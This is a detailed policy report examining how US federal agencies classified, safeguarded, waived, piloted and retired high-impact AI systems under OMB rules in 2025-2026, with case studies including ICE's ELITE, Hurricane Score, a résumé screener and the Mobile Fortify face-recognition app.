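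FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reported that the department had labeled just two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact. One of them, a system to check the identities of adults who apply to sponsor unaccompanied migrant children, was still in pre-deployment, according to FedScoop. HHS therefore had to report safeguards for at most one system, so the missing update matters less than whether HHS was right to label so few uses high-impact.

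#### Transportation and Commerce

In October 2026, the Department of Transportation revised its *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), which covers common commercial tools. Agencies may report these tools in bulk only if the use is not high-impact, so the list should not include the high-impact uses that matter here. Its data still cover October and November 2025, and the revision may have done little more than replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The State Department adopted the term the same week, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. It is unclear whether Transportation has added anything about safeguards to its main inventory.

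It is also unclear whether Commerce has published an update since April. But neither department is on AI Analytics' list of agencies with high-impact uses, so each probably had few or none to report.

### What self-reports can and cannot prove

An inventory is most convincing when an agency reports something that makes it look bad. Before 3 April, "in progress" was an acceptable answer. After that date, an agency that gave the same answer about a deployed high-impact use was admitting that it was breaking the rule, unless it had a waiver. EPA's entry, and probably NASA's, is therefore fairly good evidence that missing the deadline did not automatically stop a system. These entries cover only two systems, so they don't show how often agencies kept noncompliant systems running.

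Favorable answers prove less, because an agency can choose "yes" for a two-page impact assessment or fill the field with "in progress." GAO reviewed Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory in February and found that it contained the required information (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026), though the entries gave little detail on how well immigration enforcement tools performed. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the department had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

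Blank fields are also ambiguous, because the agency may not have done the work, may have done it without reporting it, or may not have had to answer. VA went from no safeguard sections to 90 completed entries, which shows that treating a blank as a no can be misleading.

Agencies can also get the basic facts wrong. In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) listed a real-time translation tool as being in pre-deployment. The July update listed it as deployed, with a start date of June 2025. The tool was high-impact, and ICE used it in immigration interviews. Because OMB asks about safeguards only for fully deployed uses, the wrong status meant that ICE didn't have to answer the safeguard questions in January. An outsider checking the January inventory for noncompliant systems would have skipped the tool. Bowman praised the new entry for its detail but noted that the tool had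 been running for a year before the public inventory showed it.

#### Less detail than in 2024

For the 2024 inventories, agencies had to say whether they had access to a model's documentation or source code, Gizmodo reported. OMB's 2025 form doesn't include that question. The omission matters because an agency that can't see how a vendor's model works will find it harder to test.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that some agencies' 2024 entries contained information that was missing in 2025. She singled out VA, which had described how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses. She said VA might still be taking the same care without publishing the details. VA's April update probably addresses part of this criticism, but nine mostly multiple-choice fields are a poor substitute for a description of what the department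 does.

A total such as 445 also depends partly on how each office filled in the form. In *The Clearinghouse Project*, a presentation on the federal inventories, Lee (2025) criticized OMB's central repository for merging agencies' data without standardizing them. Brookings found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as separate uses while others did not, and that some listed the same tool several times with different risk labels.

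The public inventories omit some AI uses. Agencies may withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, and AI Analytics counted 24 entries that agencies declined to describe. OMB forbids withholding a use to hide a violation or avoid embarrassment, but each agency initially decides which of its own entries to withhold. The Justice Department said it had withheld some information. Brookings noted that the inventories leave out AI used through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative.

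#### Missing identifiers

The ideal way to check whether an agency switched off a noncompliant system is to follow that system from one inventory to the next. OMB requires a permanent identifier for each use case but lets agencies remove the identifiers from their public inventories. OMB's consolidated files for 2023 and 2024 also omitted them. Without identifiers, a renamed system looks like one system that disappeared and another that is new.

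Brookings tried to get around this by matching uses by agency and name, and it matched a little over 1,000 between 2024 and 2025. Of these, 207 had been rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. Agencies listed 175 of them as high-impact in 2025 and downgraded the other 32. The remaining 144 of the 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in the 2024 inventory, about 41%, had no match.

Most of the 144 probably have ordinary explanations, such as a new name or a merger with another entry. The US Agency for International Development, which the administration dismantled in 2025, had 17 rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024. Agencies are supposed to list a discontinued use as retired for one year, but a reader can't match that listing to the earlier entry if the name has changed.

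## Reclassification, pilot status and waivers

An agency can lawfully run an AI system without the full safeguards in three ways. It can downgrade the use, run the system as a pilot, or have its Chief AI Officer waive the missing practices. When agencies downgraded the 32 uses that Brookings traced from 2024 to 2025, the minimum practices stopped applying to those uses, and the systems could keep running.

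Agencies reclassify AI uses as not high-impact far more often than they waive requirements. AI Analytics counted 110 uses in OMB's 2025 data that agencies had presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. Very few waivers are publicly known, and there appears to be no public count of certified pilots.

### Where the 110 determinations came from

Nearly half of these determinations came from Homeland Security. Among the department's active AI uses in January 2026, 51 were high-impact and 46 were presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* puts those figures at 55 and 49 for the department's whole list. FedScoop found that Health and Human Services made another 13 determinations.

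| Agency | Kept as high-impact | Determined not to be | Share determined not to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 55 | 49 | 47% |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | 13 | 87% |
| All others | 388 | 48 | 11% |

The shares are rough, because agencies can also label a use high-impact when it isn't on OMB's presumed list. Some of the gap may reflect Homeland Security's work, much of which is on that list, so the presumption will cover some minor tools its officers use. But the Justice Department also does a lot of law enforcement, and even if it had made all 48 of the remaining determinations, its share would be only 30%.

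The count of 110 also understates how often agencies removed the label, because an agency can call a use "not high-impact" without writing a determination if the use falls outside the presumed categories. The count predates the changes Homeland Security made in July 2026.

In more than half of the 32 cases where agencies removed a high-impact label, they wrote that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, according to Brookings. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including some that triage threats at FBI field offices. Eight uses gained the label over the same period, some of them in health care billing and diagnosis.

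### ELITE

The best-known determination concerns ELITE, a Palantir tool that ICE has used since June 2025 to find people it may want to arrest. According to DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, large language models extract addresses from records such as rap sheets and warrants. Officers then review the "enriched leads", decide which to act on and share those with other offices.

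The department gave two main reasons for its determination: the AI's outputs are only "normalized address data", and officers validate them as part of a fuller investigation before acting.

404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* describes ELITE as a more powerful tool. It maps potential deportation targets, brings up a dossier on each person and shows a "confidence score" for their address, using data from the health department and other agencies. The outlet had earlier reported that ICE used ELITE to decide which neighborhoods to raid.

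Both descriptions could be accurate. OMB's rules apply only to the functions that rely on AI, so if ordinary software draws the map and compiles the dossiers, the department may assess only the address extraction. It is unclear whether AI also produces the confidence score. If it does, the department's description of the outputs is incomplete.

The extraction alone might qualify as high-impact, because a wrong address can send officers to a stranger's home. If officers check the address against the warrant before they go, the AI has only saved them some searching. If they usually trust the extracted address, it is a principal basis for going to that home, even though someone else decided whom to arrest. The inventory doesn't show how often officers check. The department also can't rule out high-impact status just by pointing to the review step, because Vought wrote that a use can be high-impact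 with or without human oversight.

Varoon Mathur, a former senior adviser on AI at OMB, told FedScoop that the classification was "jarring to see".

### Labels that changed around the deadline

In April 2026 the Energy Department removed the high-impact label from the only two of its deployed AI uses that had it, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, FedScoop reported. One was Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI assistants, and the other was Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant for office software. The original labels were probably a mistake, since most of what people do with an office assistant doesn't involve decisions about anyone's rights or safety. But the rules apply to uses rather than products, so if a manager asked Copilot which job applicants to reject, that use could well be high-impact.

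EPA removed the high-impact label from an AI-powered records management system the same month, which also seems reasonable for software that files documents. It kept the label on its other high-impact use, which had missed the deadline. An agency relabeling systems to avoid the rules would probably have removed that label too.

Still, both agencies removed the labels just as the labels began to carry consequences. A deadline can prompt either an honest reassessment or avoidance, and the best way to tell which is to read the agency's reasons.

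Homeland Security's July update gave reasons for one downgrade but not for another. The unexplained one was Customs and Border Protection's downgrade of Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, for which the agency also erased the safeguard answers it had already filled in, according to FedScoop. Bowman, the lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, called this perhaps "the most troubling entry in the set". Vought requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination with its justification, so unless the agency published one elsewhere, it broke that rule. Under the Biden administration, OMB similarly told agencies to publish the full list of their active determinations by 1 December 2024.

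The department did explain its downgrade of the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications. It said the tool was an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision. But the tool also uses facial recognition to detect fraud. If a face match suggests that an applicant has applied before under another name, the match could be the main reason for a refusal, even though the officer found it through a search. Because the department gave its reasoning in writing, outsiders can dispute it. Bowman said every downgrade should have at least a written justification.

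The Transportation Security Administration's Answer Engine was the only Homeland Security use that moved up to high-impact in that update. Bowman took the change as a sign that reclassification can work.

### When AI ranks and a person decides

Many of these disputes concern tools that sort or score cases for a person who makes the final decision. The most detailed official guidance on them comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), OPM director Kupor told agencies how to apply the "principal basis" standard to hiring.

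OPM wanted agencies to use more AI. *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, an OPM blog post that accompanied the memo, described agencies as "overly cautious" in applying the high-impact standard. According to the post, the government takes 87 days on average to hire someone. The target is 80.

Kupor's test is "functional, not formal", so an agency should ask what actually justifies the decision. If an official signs off on whatever the AI recommends, the AI's output is still a principal basis for the decision. If the official reviews the evidence independently and can justify the decision from it, the output generally isn't a principal basis.

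Kupor set conditions for AI that scores or ranks applicants. Each score must trace back to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, and an official must be able to review how the AI reached it. That official must also justify the result from the underlying record, and must be someone who "would reach the same result" from the source documents. If the AI is the only scorer and nobody can review its reasoning, the use should count as high-impact.

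Suppose 400 people apply for a job, an AI model scores them all, and a manager reads the top 20 applications and hires one person. The manager can justify the hire from their own reading, but nobody read the other 380 applications, which were rejected solely because of their scores. By Kupor's test, the scores are a principal basis for those 380 rejections, so the use is high-impact.

Having someone review the other 380 at ten minutes each would take about 63 hours, which would cancel much of the benefit of using AI. For résumé screening, Kupor suggested that agencies establish accuracy through sampling and quality checks, particularly for decisions that would remove someone from consideration. Sampling is sensible, but it can show only that the model is usually right, not that an official would have rejected a particular applicant whose file nobody opened. An agency that samples carefully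 has also done some of the testing and monitoring that the high-impact label would require, so it would gain less by avoiding the label.

Read closely, the memo leaves many real ranking tools in the high-impact category. But Kupor stated near the start that decision support for evaluating applicants is generally not high-impact when the output isn't a principal basis for a decision, and he attached a template determination with blanks to fill in. A busy agency could copy the conclusion and neglect the conditions. Kupor consulted OMB but noted that the assessments were OPM's views, not official OMB determinations.

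FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought the guidance was generally positive because it gave agencies clear instructions. His main worry was that AI summaries and recommendations could strongly influence who gets hired without triggering any of the safeguards.

The same problem arises outside hiring. Health and Human Services plans to have AI do "the first cut at scoring" essays for health care scholarships, FedScoop reported. In 2024 the department labeled this use as affecting rights or safety. In 2025 it listed the use as neither high-impact nor presumed high-impact, although OMB's definition includes access to education. The tool is still in pre-deployment, so the department has time to correct the label. The lower label might be right if reviewers still read every essay carefully, but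 not if they read only the essays that score well.

ICE uses a language model to summarize and categorize tips from the public so that staff can get to urgent ones sooner. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* lists the tool as simply "not high-impact". A person still handles the tips, but an urgent tip may wait too long if the model puts it in the wrong category.

An agency might also reduce the actual risk by narrowing what a tool does, as the health department may have done with another tool. In 2024 the department planned to have AI recommend which reports about the safety of migrant children to handle first. A very similar 2025 entry mentions only extracting data from the reports and checking whether they are complete. If the department dropped the ranking, it was right to lower the tool's risk label. But if it only rewrote the description, children whose reports the AI ranks low could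 still wait longer for help.

### The argument over "principal basis"

Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that "principal basis" was "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, objected that the phrase makes little technical sense. High-impact AI usually informs a person's decision, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much the output influenced it. She thought the wording might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She suggested asking instead whether the AI is "part of the decision-making process", which is easier to answer.

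Vought's memorandum partly supports this criticism. In it, he recognizes that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision. Kupor used almost the same words to describe outputs that are not a principal basis for a decision when the record independently justifies it. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can carry some risk without being high-impact, but they leave a lot of influential software without mandatory safeguards.

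The case for the narrower standard is that safeguards take time and should be proportionate to the risk, as Vought wrote. Some commenters on the Biden administration's draft rules had complained that the definitions could cover innocuous uses, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Friedler's test would make this problem worse. A caseworker's search engine and the software that turns a scanned form into text are both part of the decision-making process. Requiring an independently reviewed impact assessment for each would take staff away from riskier systems.

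Many of the downgraded tools seem to be of this kind. For example, the health department's other Palantir tool extracts facts about separated families from free text and flags missing information. Staff used to track this information by hand, and inconsistently, so the AI may well make the process safer. But Anex-Ries objected to the downgrade because the margin for error with these children is "extremely low".

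An agency may have assessed the risk of AI uses that it doesn't label high-impact. NASA first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then decided they didn't meet the criteria. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that all of the agency's uses had been through an impact assessment.

The definition seems usable, but agencies give too little evidence that they apply it properly. Anex-Ries complained that the health department's justifications were two sentences long. That is enough to say that an official reviews the output, but not to describe what the official reads, how often they disagree with the AI or what happens to the cases they never see. Just Security had similarly criticized Homeland Security's earlier determinations, some of which relied on human review even though people tend to defer to automated outputs.

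### Pilots and other changes of status

In July 2026, ICE changed the status of its License Plate Capture and Analysis tool from deployed to pilot and removed its answers about safeguards without giving a reason, FedScoop reported. ICE had labeled the use high-impact, and OMB presumes that tracking private vehicles over time in public places is high-impact. In January, ICE had answered "in progress" to every safeguard question. By July, the same answers would have shown noncompliance unless ICE had a waiver.

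It is hard to see how the tool meets all of Vought's conditions for a pilot:

- The exemption covers pilots for a "proposed" use, but the department reported that this tool became operational in September 2025.
- A pilot must be limited in scale and duration. By July this one was about ten months old, and OMB's inventory form doesn't ask how large a pilot is or when it will end.
- The Chief AI Officer must certify the pilot. The form doesn't ask about that either.
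- People must be able to opt in and out where possible. Drivers can hardly opt out of having their plates read, so this condition probably has no effect here.
- The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. ICE had reported work in progress on all of them, so at least some were presumably practicable.

ICE may have changed the system's status in July because the January status was wrong. OMB's form uses a single field for the date a system became operational and the date a pilot began, so September 2025 could be the start of a pilot. Long pilots aren't unusual. In January the Coast Guard still listed a camera system for spotting people in the water as a pilot, though it had been running since September 2024. But a correction would not explain why ICE deleted the safeguard answers.

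VA, by contrast, moved four high-impact uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired, according to FedScoop. OMB defines pre-deployment as the development or acquisition stage, so that status doesn't permit an agency to keep using a system. The inventory doesn't show whether VA stopped using all four. If it stopped, it did what the halt clause requires of noncompliant systems, whether or not the clause was the reason. If staff kept using any of them, the new status was false for those uses.

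The health department lists iVeri-Fi, an identity-checking tool it labels high-impact, as pre-deployment, but the tool already seems to be in use. A contractor began using it in 2024, and it is part of a system for eligibility workers. OMB's rules cover AI that others use on an agency's behalf, so they apply to the contractor's use. Unless the tool qualifies as a pilot or has a waiver, the department should have applied the safeguards by April or stopped using it.

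### Waivers

Of the two grounds for a waiver, an increase in overall risk will rarely apply, because it is hard to argue that a requirement such as training a system's operators makes anyone less safe. Agencies can more easily claim an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.

The change of administration probably didn't make waivers much easier to justify, because OMB's 2024 reporting guidance gives the same two grounds as the current test in almost identical words. However, Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, described the current test as more permissive than the Biden administration's.

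Waivers are rare. FedScoop found that most agencies' inventories don't mention them, and that a few list a waiver as a possible answer but never use it. Langevin reported that the Labor Department and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency expected to grant none. She listed existing waivers at Homeland Security and the General Services Administration as undisclosed.

The clearest example is at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory, which uses AI to search documents for lessons learned from past work. Energy reported that its Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review and told OMB. But it also labeled the use "not high-impact", so there was no required review to waive. Energy may have applied the practices voluntarily and documented the one it skipped, or someone may have picked the wrong answer to the form's multiple-choice question about independent review.

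#### Why agencies rarely use them

Waivers are the hardest of the three exceptions to obtain, and agencies have to tell OMB about them soonest.

| Exception | Who approves it | When OMB hears about it | What the agency must publish | Known number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determination | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer | On request, according to the body of M-25-21, or annually, according to its summary table | A summary with reasons, due by 3 April 2026 | 110 |
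| Pilot | The Chief AI Officer | No separate report required | Its stage in the inventory | 440 pilots at all risk levels |
| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer, who can't delegate the decision | Within 30 days | A summary with reasons, due by 3 April 2026 | One clear example, at Los Alamos |

An agency would rarely choose a waiver if it could instead determine that the system is not high-impact. That determination also removes all the required practices, whereas a system with a waiver is still labeled high-impact and must follow the practices that were not waived.

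Agencies hardly use waivers, yet waivers now receive the closest scrutiny of any exception, partly because of objections to the 2024 draft rules. Some critics told OMB that Chief AI Officers would have too much discretion over waivers, and proposed publishing the requests, setting time limits or abolishing waivers. OMB responded by requiring annual certification and a public summary of each waiver. Vought kept those requirements in 2025 but let lower-ranking officials make determinations.

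Agencies may also have little need for waivers, because several practices include qualifiers that let agencies mark a safeguard as not applicable. In OMB's data, agencies marked the appeals process as not applicable more than twice as often as they reported having one.

Neither explanation applies to a system like EPA's, where required work was unfinished after the deadline and the agency reported no waiver or shutdown.

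Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach, and Kupor's memo includes a sample justification that agencies can adapt. More waivers would not necessarily be a bad sign, because an agency that grants one has to name the missing safeguard and explain why it is missing. The public learned less than that about the license plate tool.

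## Individual systems: retirements and the Mobile Fortify case

Many risky systems kept running under exceptions, but some stopped. AI Analytics counted 314 retired uses among the 3,611 in the 2025 inventory, or about 9%. If agencies enforce the halt clause, some of these should be systems that lacked safeguards. But it is hard to find even one that an agency clearly stopped for that reason, partly because "retired" covers much more than systems an agency switched off.

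### What "retired" covers

The 9% figure understates the share of uses that agencies retired. OMB defines a retired use as one that the agency listed the year before, so it is fairer to divide by the 2,133 uses in the 2024 inventory, which gives about 15%. According to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026), VA retired 72 uses, almost a third of the 227 it had listed in 2024.

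Few of these retirements can have been a response to the April 2026 deadline, because much of OMB's consolidated file seems to predate it. An agency might have dropped a weak system early to avoid the work of complying, but M-25-21 did not yet require agencies to stop using any system. M-24-10's halt clause was in force until April 2025, but most of the systems at risk of being halted under it seem to have had extensions.

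Some retired uses had never been in operation. VA planned to use a tool called MARS to identify IT incident tickets that pointed to a risk to patients. It listed the tool as "initiated" in 2024 and as retired a year later. VA had 130 uses in operation in 2024 and 97 at other stages, so in principle all 72 retirements could have been unfinished projects like MARS. The number in operation rose to 138.

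Sometimes an agency removes software from its AI inventory but keeps using it. Shah (2025), in *Five Findings from an Analysis*, reviewed Homeland Security's 2024 inventory for the advocacy group Just Futures Law. She found that the department had ended some of its "retired" uses but had removed others only because it decided they were not AI. Removing them can be a fair correction, but someone whose immigration case goes through that software would notice no difference.

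The inventories rarely help distinguish these cases. Military Times found that VA's inventory didn't explain why the department had deactivated particular systems, including health care and training tools. Homeland Security explained in a blog post by Hysen that it dropped Fivecast ONYX for lack of money.

### Systems that agencies retired or deleted in 2026

The 2026 updates are more useful because agencies made them around or after the second deadline. FedScoop compared Homeland Security's January and July inventories and found four retired systems and one deleted entry. In April, FedScoop had found another retired system at the State Department. It reported no official reason for any of the six changes and no replacement for any of the systems.

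| System | Agency | Time in use | Safeguards before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Score | ICE | About seven years, from February 2019 | Marked complete, inapplicable or precluded |
| AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool | ICE | Six months at most, from January 2026 | Several in progress, including testing |
| FLIR 280 HD | Coast Guard | Less than two years, from September 2024 | Listed as a pilot, so largely exempt |
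| Source code development tool | CBP | Apparently none | Not high-impact, so none required |
| Unnamed high-impact use | State | Not reported | Listed as a pilot, so largely exempt |
| AskTSA | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Up to 19 months, from December 2024 | Not reported |

The halt clause could not have applied to CBP's tool because the tool was still in pre-deployment in January and was not high-impact.

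#### Hurricane Score

ICE used Hurricane Score to help decide how closely to monitor people it had released from detention while their immigration cases continued. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly 200,000 people were in the monitoring program. According to DHS's January 2026 inventory entry, *Hurricane Score*, an officer or analyst entered case details, and a machine-learning model trained on inactive cases returned a score from 1 to 5. A high score meant the person seemed likely to abscond. Officers could consider the score, along with other factors, when tightening or loosening the person's monitoring.

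The department reported that it had finished the testing, impact assessment, monitoring and training for Hurricane Score, and that the Chief AI Officer had done the independent review. It marked the fail-safe as not applicable and answered that law, operational limits or government guidance precluded an appeal. M-25-21 qualifies both requirements, so the department could argue that the system complied. A lack of safeguards would therefore be an unlikely reason for ICE to shut it down.

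The entry does contain two possible problems. The department listed sex and age among the model's inputs. Hysen's 2024 bias test measured accuracy, but a model can be equally accurate for men and women and still score a man higher than a woman with the same record. An accuracy test can't settle whether that is acceptable, because that is a policy question.

The department also reported that Hurricane Score had no authorization to operate, the usual security approval. It may have run inside a larger system that had one. If not, ICE had a reason to shut it down unrelated to the AI rules, though it would be strange to act on that reason only after seven years.

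Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings researcher, had a simpler guess, telling FedScoop that the score "didn't actually help them in the way that they intended". Officers were supposed to treat the score as one factor among many, so they could presumably keep reviewing cases without it. It is unclear whether ICE now uses another model for this.

#### The résumé screener

ICE's résumé screener is the best candidate for a halt under the rule. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to review and score applicants' résumés. ICE started using it in January 2026, while pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment, an independent review and monitoring protocols were all still in progress, as FedScoop reported at the time. The rule required ICE to stop using the screener if that work wasn't finished by 3 April and ICE had no waiver. ICE had stopped using it by July.

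The timing is consistent with enforcement, but ICE may have had other reasons to drop the tool. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé-screening tool led ICE to send recruits to offices without training. FedScoop could not establish whether this was the same tool, but if it was, ICE had an obvious practical reason to drop it. The agency was also under scrutiny for how fast it was hiring and how well it vetted people. These problems may have mattered more than the tool's unfinished impact assessment.

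OMB's form includes the date a use began but not the date it ended, so it doesn't show when ICE retired the tool. A shutdown in the first days of April would suggest that the deadline prompted it, while one in June would suggest that ICE kept using the tool for two months after it should have stopped.

#### The two pilots and AskTSA

FLIR 280 HD was the Coast Guard's long-running pilot for spotting people in the water. If the Chief AI Officer had certified the pilot, the halt clause gave no reason to end it. Pilots also end for ordinary reasons, such as poor results or lack of money. The Coast Guard may also have kept the camera and dropped only the automatic detection.

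The State Department told FedScoop that it had decommissioned nothing, yet its April inventory listed as retired a high-impact use that had been a pilot a few months earlier. Perhaps the department doesn't count ending a pilot as decommissioning. Either way, it did not claim to have enforced the rule.

AskTSA sorted questions from the public and summarized customers' concerns for the human agents who answered them. TSA deleted the tool's inventory entry instead of marking it as retired. OMB allows agencies to remove earlier entries that "no longer meet the inclusion criteria", but ending a use does not by itself justify removal, so TSA should have marked the entry as retired if it stopped using the tool. If the tool is still running, TSA must have decided that it no longer belonged in the inventory, which is hard to reconcile with a description that includes summarizing text. The deletion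 is therefore poor evidence that TSA stopped using AskTSA.

### Whether any agency blamed missing safeguards

Three agencies came close to saying that they had stopped systems for noncompliance, but none of them named one.

The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. It may have stopped some systems that failed, but the statement would also be true if every system had passed. OMB's form has no stage for a system that an agency has suspended and may restart, so a reader of the inventory couldn't tell a pause from a retirement or a return to development.

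VA's statement has the same ambiguity. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told Military Times that "any use case that cannot be brought into compliance is discontinued", which describes a policy but doesn't show whether VA has ever had to apply it. The four high-impact uses that VA moved out of deployed status lend its claim some support, because at least some of these were probably real halts and noncompliance is a plausible reason for them.

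NASA's claim that it had "removed" such uses is the most direct of the three because it describes a completed action, but NASA may have removed only their inventory entries.

Some agencies may have enforced the rule even though none named a system it had halted. An agency that announced a halt would be admitting that it had run a risky system without the required safeguards, perhaps for years. OMB's form would let the agency mark the system as retired instead and say nothing more.

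There is also a possible case from the first deadline. Shah reported that by the end of 2024 Homeland Security had shut down Asylum Text Analytics, which looked for signs of fraud in asylum applications, and a model that predicted whether the department would approve a type of visa application. She credited pressure from civil rights groups, which had demanded that the department shut down AI programs they considered harmful. Her own organization had taken part in that campaign, which gave her some reason to credit it. Even if she was right, the rule could also have played a role. Hysen's office reviewed every AI use in the department for compliance during 2024, and a tool that critics were already attacking would have been easy to give up.

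### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that immigration officers use on the street, is a better test of the halt clause than the résumé screener and Hurricane Score, which were tools for office work. The department labeled the app high-impact, officers used it regularly, and two months before the deadline ICE reported that none of the safeguards was finished.

#### How the app works

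With the Mobile Fortify app, an officer can scan someone's face, take contactless fingerprints or photograph an identity document. According to *Mobile Fortify*, ICE's entry for the app in DHS's inventory, the phone sends this data to CBP, which submits it to the government's biometric matching systems for comparison with existing records. The app then displays possible matches with biographical information. Separate software reads the text on identity documents so that officers can run further checks.

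The databases behind Mobile Fortify hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Agents had used the app on American protesters and on people they suspected of being in the country illegally.

Searching a larger collection is likely to produce more wrong matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100 million comparisons. A search of one million images would almost never produce a wrong match, but a search of 1.2 billion would produce about 12. It is unclear how much of the collection the app searches each time, and good software will rank the right person above most of the wrong ones. But if the right person isn't in the database, every match is wrong. So an agency needs to test such an app under the conditions in which officers use it, including poor light and people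 who turn away.

#### From launch to the January inventory

The department prepared a privacy threshold analysis of the app in February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline. This short document is used to decide whether a system needs a full privacy assessment. ICE dates the app's first operational use to 20 May. The public learned of the app on 26 June, when 404 Media published leaked emails in which ICE told its deportation officers to use it on people they could not identify. Until then, the government had used biometric identification mainly at ports of entry.

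Critics soon objected that ICE had skipped steps. EPIC (2025) argued in a coalition letter that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specific to the app, although the threshold analysis called for one. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats complained in a fact sheet that ICE had deployed the app while it was still in beta testing.

ICE's own entry in January 2026 supports the general complaint. Eight months after launch, it gave these answers:

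- **Testing, impact assessment and independent review:** in progress
- **Monitoring:** ICE was still developing the protocols
- **Operator training:** the same answer about monitoring protocols, which probably means that someone chose the wrong option
- **Fail-safe, appeals and public feedback:** in progress
- **Potential impacts:** ICE would identify them during the impact assessment

The last answer is the most striking. ICE had put the app in officers' hands before it had written down what could go wrong.

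ICE also wrote that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the underlying models, because CBP owns and operates them with technology from the vendor NEC. CBP has a separate entry for the app, which is also labeled high-impact and has unfinished safeguards. It makes sense for a model's owner to do most of the technical testing, but ICE's use differs from CBP's traditional one. Testing on travelers who stand still in front of an airport camera does little to show how well the models work on a phone picture of someone on a dark street. ICE would also have to train its own officers and offer its own route for appeals.

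None of this violated the halt clause before 3 April. ICE did report having an authorization to operate, so the app had at least passed a security review.

#### The department's defense

In its inventory entry, ICE argued that officers in the field often have limited information and, without the app, have to check several systems. It said that identifying people faster with the app helps with immigration enforcement, criminal investigations and the protection of victims. The department told *The Washington Post* that the app was subject to "formal privacy oversight", with "strict limits" on access to the data, its use and how long the department keeps it, according to an article from Vanderbilt Law School.

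The practical argument has some merit, because officers also make mistakes without an app, and a quick, correct match could spare a citizen carrying no papers a trip to a detention center. But that benefit depends on how often the matches are correct, which the unfinished testing was supposed to measure.

The privacy argument is weaker. According to an internal document that 404 Media obtained, people can't decline a scan, and the department keeps the images, including those of citizens, for 15 years. Few people would call that a strict limit, even if the rules are firm. Privacy oversight also doesn't replace the AI safeguards, because a department could guard the images perfectly and still arrest the wrong person after a false match.

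#### Lawsuits and the audit

In January 2026 the State of Illinois and the City of Chicago sued over the department's immigration enforcement, including its use of the Mobile Fortify app. They alleged that ICE had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. If so, officers had made roughly 400 scans a day since the launch. The total has probably grown since the lawsuit was filed.

Biometric Update reported that the plaintiffs called the stored images a de facto biometric registry of people inside the country and complained that the department had rolled back its own safeguards. One of those safeguards was a 2023 directive that, according to Hysen, required rigorous testing of face recognition and prohibited officers from using it as the sole basis for any law enforcement action. Those two rules address the main dangers of a false match more directly than most of OMB's minimum practices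 do.

*Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, describes another lawsuit, in which the group seeks records that show how ICE uses the app and what it means for civil rights. It is unclear how far either case has progressed. Even if Illinois and Chicago win, the ruling might not involve OMB's rules, which outsiders can't enforce.

Democrats in Congress have tried to restrict the app, and two senators asked the inspector general to look into the department's immigration surveillance purchases. Cuffari (2026), the inspector general, replied that his office had announced an audit on 4 February. The auditors would examine how the department collects biometric and personal data for immigration enforcement, and whether it manages, shares and secures that data lawfully. This should cover much of what Mobile Fortify does, but the stated objective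 doesn't include the AI safeguards. The auditors could find that ICE stores its scans properly without checking whether the matches are accurate. The same office reported in 2025 that the department had left 66 AI uses off its inventory, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

#### After the deadline

ICE had 65 days between the January inventory and the deadline to finish every safeguard, and a partial government shutdown limited the department's operations for part of that time. ICE could have finished, but it had not completed the work in the previous eight months, so it seems more likely that at least some of it was still incomplete on 3 April. In that case, ICE had to stop using the app unless the Chief AI Officer had granted a waiver. FedScoop's April survey described the app as still in use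 and didn't mention a waiver for it.

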